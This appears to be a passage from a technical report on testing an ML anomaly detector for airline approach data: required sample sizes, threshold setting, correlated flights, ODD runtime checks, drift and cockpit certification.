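Exceedance rules can find most of these events, so the airline can test the detector against known answers. The detector's real purpose is to find significant anomalies that no rule covers, and only expert review can measure how well it does that.

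The ODD uses the kinds of parameter that Kaakai and colleagues describe.

| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Boeing 737-800 and Airbus A320, with listed recorder layouts |
| Runways | 90 listed runways with a three-degree glide slope |
| Wind | Headwind up to 30 knots, tailwind up to 10, crosswind up to 25 |
| Sampling | Every variable at least once a second, aligned to within half a second |
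| Missing data | Gaps of up to three seconds, and no more than 2% of any variable |
| Sensors | No known fault or stuck value |
| Required inputs | Include landing weight, from which the software calculates VREF |
| Speed, path and configuration | No limits |

The last row keeps unsafe flying inside the ODD, and landing weight gives the model the target speed that NASA's data lack.

### An alarm budget and a miss limit

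The airline gives its analysts 40 hours a month to review false alarms. If each one takes 10 minutes, they can review 240 a month, or eight a day, which is a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

It also sets a maximum miss rate of 10% for each type of event. This would be too lenient for a detector that replaced the exceedance rules, but here the rules still catch most of the listed events. Even so, none of the unsupervised models in NASA's 2026 study would meet that limit.

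Suppose the limits for cockpit use are a 1% miss rate and one false alarm in 10,000 normal approaches. These figures are also invented, and a safety assessment might require stricter ones.

### How many flights the test needs

If a detector misses a share p of events, and the events are independent, the chance that it catches all n events in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which a test with no misses would have only a 5% chance of happening:

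(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/n approximation to surgeons for samples of more than 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

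Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, turn the formula round to find the required number of cases:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes 299 events with no misses. By the same formula, showing a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 normal approaches with no alarms. The next table also gives the number of cases needed if the test allows some errors.

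| Limit to show with 95% confidence | No errors | One error | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% miss rate (analysts) | 29 | 46 | 76 |
| 1% miss rate (cockpit) | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 0.5% false-alarm rate (analysts) | about 600 | about 950 | about 1,550 |
| 0.01% false-alarm rate (cockpit) | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 77,500 |

The airline has to choose a column before the test. If it adds flights after each miss until the result looks good, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

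A test that allows no errors is short but will often fail a good detector. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the cockpit limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 events. Allowing up to three misses in 773 events raises its chance of passing to 46%.

The closer the true rate is to the limit, the more cases the test needs. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, gives sample sizes for a true rate of 5%. An expected upper bound of 7.5% requires 312 cases, 6% requires 1,564, and 5.25% requires 21,716.

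### Fixing the threshold before the test

Any detector can pass a test for missed events if someone lowers the threshold afterwards until it flags every event. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues choose the threshold this way for software that estimates shoppers' ages, then measure how many adults it wrongly stops. They warn that choosing the threshold after the test could make reliability look better than it is.

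Requiring every known case to be caught also lets outliers strongly influence the threshold. In the simulation, catching all 600 under-18s meant stopping everyone whose estimated age was below 26.9, because one estimate was far too high. A different sample of 1,500 needed a threshold of only 25.1.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the threshold from a chosen miss rate. Its method, conformal prediction, ranks the scores of known unsafe flights and places the threshold so that a new unsafe flight has at most the chosen chance of being missed. Feldman, Harp and colleagues calibrated it on 50 unsafe simulated flights at a time and tested it on 500 others, and the miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. The guarantee assumes that new unsafe flights come from the same population as the calibration flights.

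It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 known events, the airline could set the threshold just low enough to flag them all. The miss rate would then average 1%, but there would be a 37% chance that the actual rate was higher. To be 95% confident in a 1% limit, the airline would still need 299 events. It would set the threshold on one group of flights and count the errors on another.

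### Flights that resemble each other

The sample sizes assume independent flights, but approaches to the same runway share its terrain, procedures and typical winds. If the detector misses one late-flap approach there, it may miss others for the same reason.

Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, handles the same problem with animals from the same herd by using a design effect:

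D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of cases in each group, and ρ measures how alike the cases within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of cases by D gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the 300 events come from 30 runways, ten from each, and ρ is 0.1. D is then 1.9, so the test provides only as much information as about 158 independent events, and the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 1.9% instead of 1%. Doubling the number of events at each runway raises the effective sample size only to about 207. The effective sample size would stay below 300 however many events the airline collected at those 30 runways, so the airline would need more runways to reach it.

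Large samples of normal flights can lose even more. With 30,000 approaches spread over 30 runways, a ρ of only 0.01 gives a D of about 11, which cuts the effective sample to about 2,700 and raises the bound on the false-alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that in the extreme case, where all the cases in a group are identical, measuring more than one has no advantage.

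The airline would have to estimate ρ from its own results. It would also have to repeat the calculation for flights by the same aircraft and for flights on the same day of bad weather, because sharing either also makes flights alike.

### Rare events and unknown ones

Each type of event needs its own sample. The next table shows how long the airline would take to record enough events of each type, counting all its flights and treating them as independent.

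| Event | 76 events (10% limit, three misses allowed) | 299 events (1% limit, no misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 10 days | 37 days |
| Too high | 19 days | 75 days |
| Late flaps | 24 days | 93 days |
| Too slow | 95 days | 1 year |
| Misaligned | 6.5 years | 26 years |

The airline can't wait 26 years to test for misalignment. It could pool events with other airlines or create some in a simulator, but it should report the simulator results separately because simulated events may be easier to detect. If it does neither, it should state that it has not established the detector's miss rate for misalignment.

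Combining all five types would hide the gap. A sample of 300 events drawn in their natural proportions would probably include no misaligned approaches, so a detector that misses every misaligned approach could still pass.

Unknown kinds of failure need a different calculation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the "missing mass", the chance that the next case will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Testing stops when this bound falls below a chosen value. The bound remains valid even if testers check the results repeatedly and stop when they look good, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound.

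The missing mass is the probability that the next case shows a type of failure not yet seen. A standard rough estimate is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. Suppose experts review 30,000 approaches and find six kinds of missed event that each occur once. The estimate is 6 in 30,000, so an airline with 1,600 flights a day should expect a new kind of miss about every three days. The estimate depends on experts recognising each new kind.

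### The tests

**Held-out airports and periods.** The airline trains the model on 60 of its 90 runways and tests it on the other 30, using flights from the following year. It also tests new flights at the old runways, to separate the effects of time and place. No airport should have runways in both groups. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find runways in camera images, and split their data by runway because images of the same runway are so similar. If the 30 test runways have a third of the traffic, collecting the events there will take about three times as long as the table suggests.

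An overall score depends on the mix of cases tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With Germany's actual ratio of cats to dogs, accuracy is 90.7%. The airline should therefore publish recall for each event type and, if it needs a single figure, weight the results by its own mix of events.

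**Noise and sensor faults.** Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of image corruption at three strengths, which gave them 15 altered copies of the test set. A similar grid for flight data could use these invented values:

| Fault | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random airspeed noise (standard deviation) | 1 knot | 3 knots | 6 knots |
| Constant airspeed error, high or low | 2 knots | 5 knots | 10 knots |
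| Altitude stuck | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Flap position missing | 3 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Variables out of step | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 3 seconds |

For each cell, the airline counts false alarms, misses and flights that the software excludes from assessment. Exclusion is the right result when a fault, such as a 10-second gap, lies outside the ODD. The test must include approaches with events as well as normal ones, because some faults hide events without causing false alarms.

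The kind of fault can matter as much as its strength. The runway network was wrong on 20% of unaltered images, 29% of images with the strongest fog and 82% of images with the strongest random noise.

Each month, experts review 100 randomly chosen flights that the detector did not flag, mixed with flagged ones, without seeing the detector's scores. If they find no significant event in 1,200 unflagged flights over a year, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such events among unflagged flights is about 0.25%. At this airline, that could still mean up to about 120 missed events a month, so the review can reveal a common hazard that the detector overlooks but cannot rule out rare ones.

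### Checking that each flight is inside the ODD

Test results apply only to flights like those in the test, so the software needs to check that each recording comes from such a flight before scoring it. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tried such checks on a drone standing in for an air taxi (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*). A neural network on board had to detect people, represented by mannequins, near the landing site. Its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to operate in, covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical.

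The drone made 12 flights and recorded 6,993 images. The researchers planned six of the flights with a height, speed or camera angle outside the ODD. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images and compared the network's results with and without the images taken outside these limits.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the ODD only | 96% | 87% |

The scores are higher in the second row because the researchers left out images the network handled badly, not because the network improved. For those images, a pilot would have to look for people without the network's help. The everyday gain would probably be smaller, since an operator would not normally plan half its flights outside the ODD. Torens and colleagues do not report how many usable images the checks would reject.

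Another check measured brightness, saturation, contrast and the number of edges in each image. On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. Only the edge measurement clearly changed, from at least 0.1 on flights without tape to at most 0.01 with it.

Runtime checks also raise false alarms. Dario and colleagues tested three checks on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. The runway network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

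| Check | Wrong results caught (share of all images) | Correct results rejected (share of all images) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position and attitude are inside the ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties resemble the training data | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's internal values look normal | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

Together, the checks caught about half of the network's errors, but the network had been right about three out of four of the images they rejected. With mild random noise, the image check caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the images. Dario and colleagues think the availability of systems with such checks is still too low for safety-critical use.

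A check that rejects anything unlike the training data would reject an approach at 220 knots, which is what an anomaly detector is meant to find. The airline's checks should therefore reject only unsuitable recordings and conditions, such as a gap in the data, two airspeed sensors that disagree or an unlisted runway, and should pass unusual flying on to the detector.

Events on flights that the software does not assess should count as misses. If it does not assess 5% of approaches and flags 95% of the events on the rest, it misses about 9.8% of all events, just within the 10% limit. The exceedance rules should still run on unassessed flights where the necessary data are usable.

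### Drift and retraining

A flight can be inside the operational design domain while the airline's flights as a whole are changing. Each month, the airline compares the distributions of the detector's inputs and scores with those from the test period, separately for each aircraft type and runway. A jump on one aircraft suggests a sensor fault, while a jump at one runway suggests a new procedure.

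*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) automates a similar distinction. The researchers simulated an aircraft taxiing by camera and ran two monitors to tell added sensor noise from a move to a new runway. Each monitor tracks a martingale, a running score that tends to grow only if the data have changed. In 100 trials, the monitors identified both changes correctly and raised no false alerts. By the 3/n rule, the false-alert rate could still be as high as about 3% per trial.

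Drift in the inputs does not show how recall has changed. The exceedance rules can help with this, which is another reason to keep them. Suppose the rules find 60 late-flap approaches a month, of which the detector normally flags 51 (85%). If it flags only 42 one month, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and the airline should investigate.

If a change in the flight data reflects a hazard, a model retrained on recent flights may classify that hazard as normal. Analysts should find out why the data changed before retraining.

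Earlier test results no longer apply once a model is retrained, so the airline would repeat the tests, including the fault grid, with some flights that no earlier version has been tested on. If it reused the same test set for every version and kept the version that scored best, it would gradually select models that suit those flights. After the tests, it could run the old and new versions on the same flights for a month. If they disagreed on 200 of 48,000 flights, experts could review all 200. They would still need the random review to find events that both versions miss.

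### The same detector in the cockpit

The analysts' version scores an approach after landing. A cockpit version would have to score the approach while it was still under way, using only the data recorded so far, so it would need a different window and threshold. Some data cleaning would be impossible, such as filling a gap using the values before and after it. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the tests at each height where the system could raise an alert.

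Suppose a problem begins at 700 feet and the crew needs an alert by 500 feet. At 740 feet per minute, the aircraft descends that distance in about 16 seconds. A rule that waits for 15 high scores in a row would use 14 of those seconds, leaving about two for the first high score to appear and for computing. The crew then needs time to react, and the TCAS standard allows five seconds for this. The monitor that Feldman and colleagues tested gives only 0.25 seconds' warning, far too little by that standard.

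The computer would also have to finish every calculation on time. For example, the drone collision-avoidance system in the MLEAP project has to run once a second, according to EASA. An average computing time of half a second would not be enough if some calculations took three seconds.

On the ground, the detector can run on an ordinary server. Werner and colleagues list separate standards for airborne use: ARP4754A for developing the system, DO-178 for its software, DO-254 for its hardware and ARP4761A for assessing its safety. The maker would also need the learning-assurance evidence, and the ODD checks would need certification too. Torens and colleagues note that certification would require independent hardware for the model and its monitor, which their flight tests did not address.

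If the input check fails in flight, the system should stop giving alerts and indicate to the crew that it is unavailable. Torens and colleagues also discuss the danger of switching rapidly between a learned function and its backup. An approach alert that repeatedly switched off and on would distract the crew when they were busiest.

The safety assessment has to consider what a wrong alert could cause. Torens and colleagues point out that falsely detecting a person on the landing site is not immediately dangerous if the air taxi can land elsewhere, but could become dangerous if it runs out of other places to land. Similarly, a needless go-around may be only a nuisance at 1,000 feet with plenty of fuel, but it is more serious just before touchdown or when fuel is low. One error could also affect many flights. If the system stored the wrong glide-slope angle for a runway, every crew landing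 there might get an alert to go around.

At the proposed limit of one false alarm in 10,000 approaches, this airline would have a false alarm about every six days. If only one approach in 10,000 were dangerous enough to justify an alert, about half of all alerts would be false even if the detector caught every dangerous approach. Showing that a detector meets a stricter limit of 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million normal approaches without an alarm, or 51 years of the airline's flights.

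Simulation can reduce that number. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose simulated conditions where failure is likely. They then weight each result by how often its conditions should occur in service. The method needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the alternatives they compared, and they report its use to supplement FAA certification work on an autonomous cargo aircraft. But the estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the assumed frequencies. If the simulator never produces two airspeed sensors with the same error, the method cannot estimate how often that fault would cause a wrong alert.
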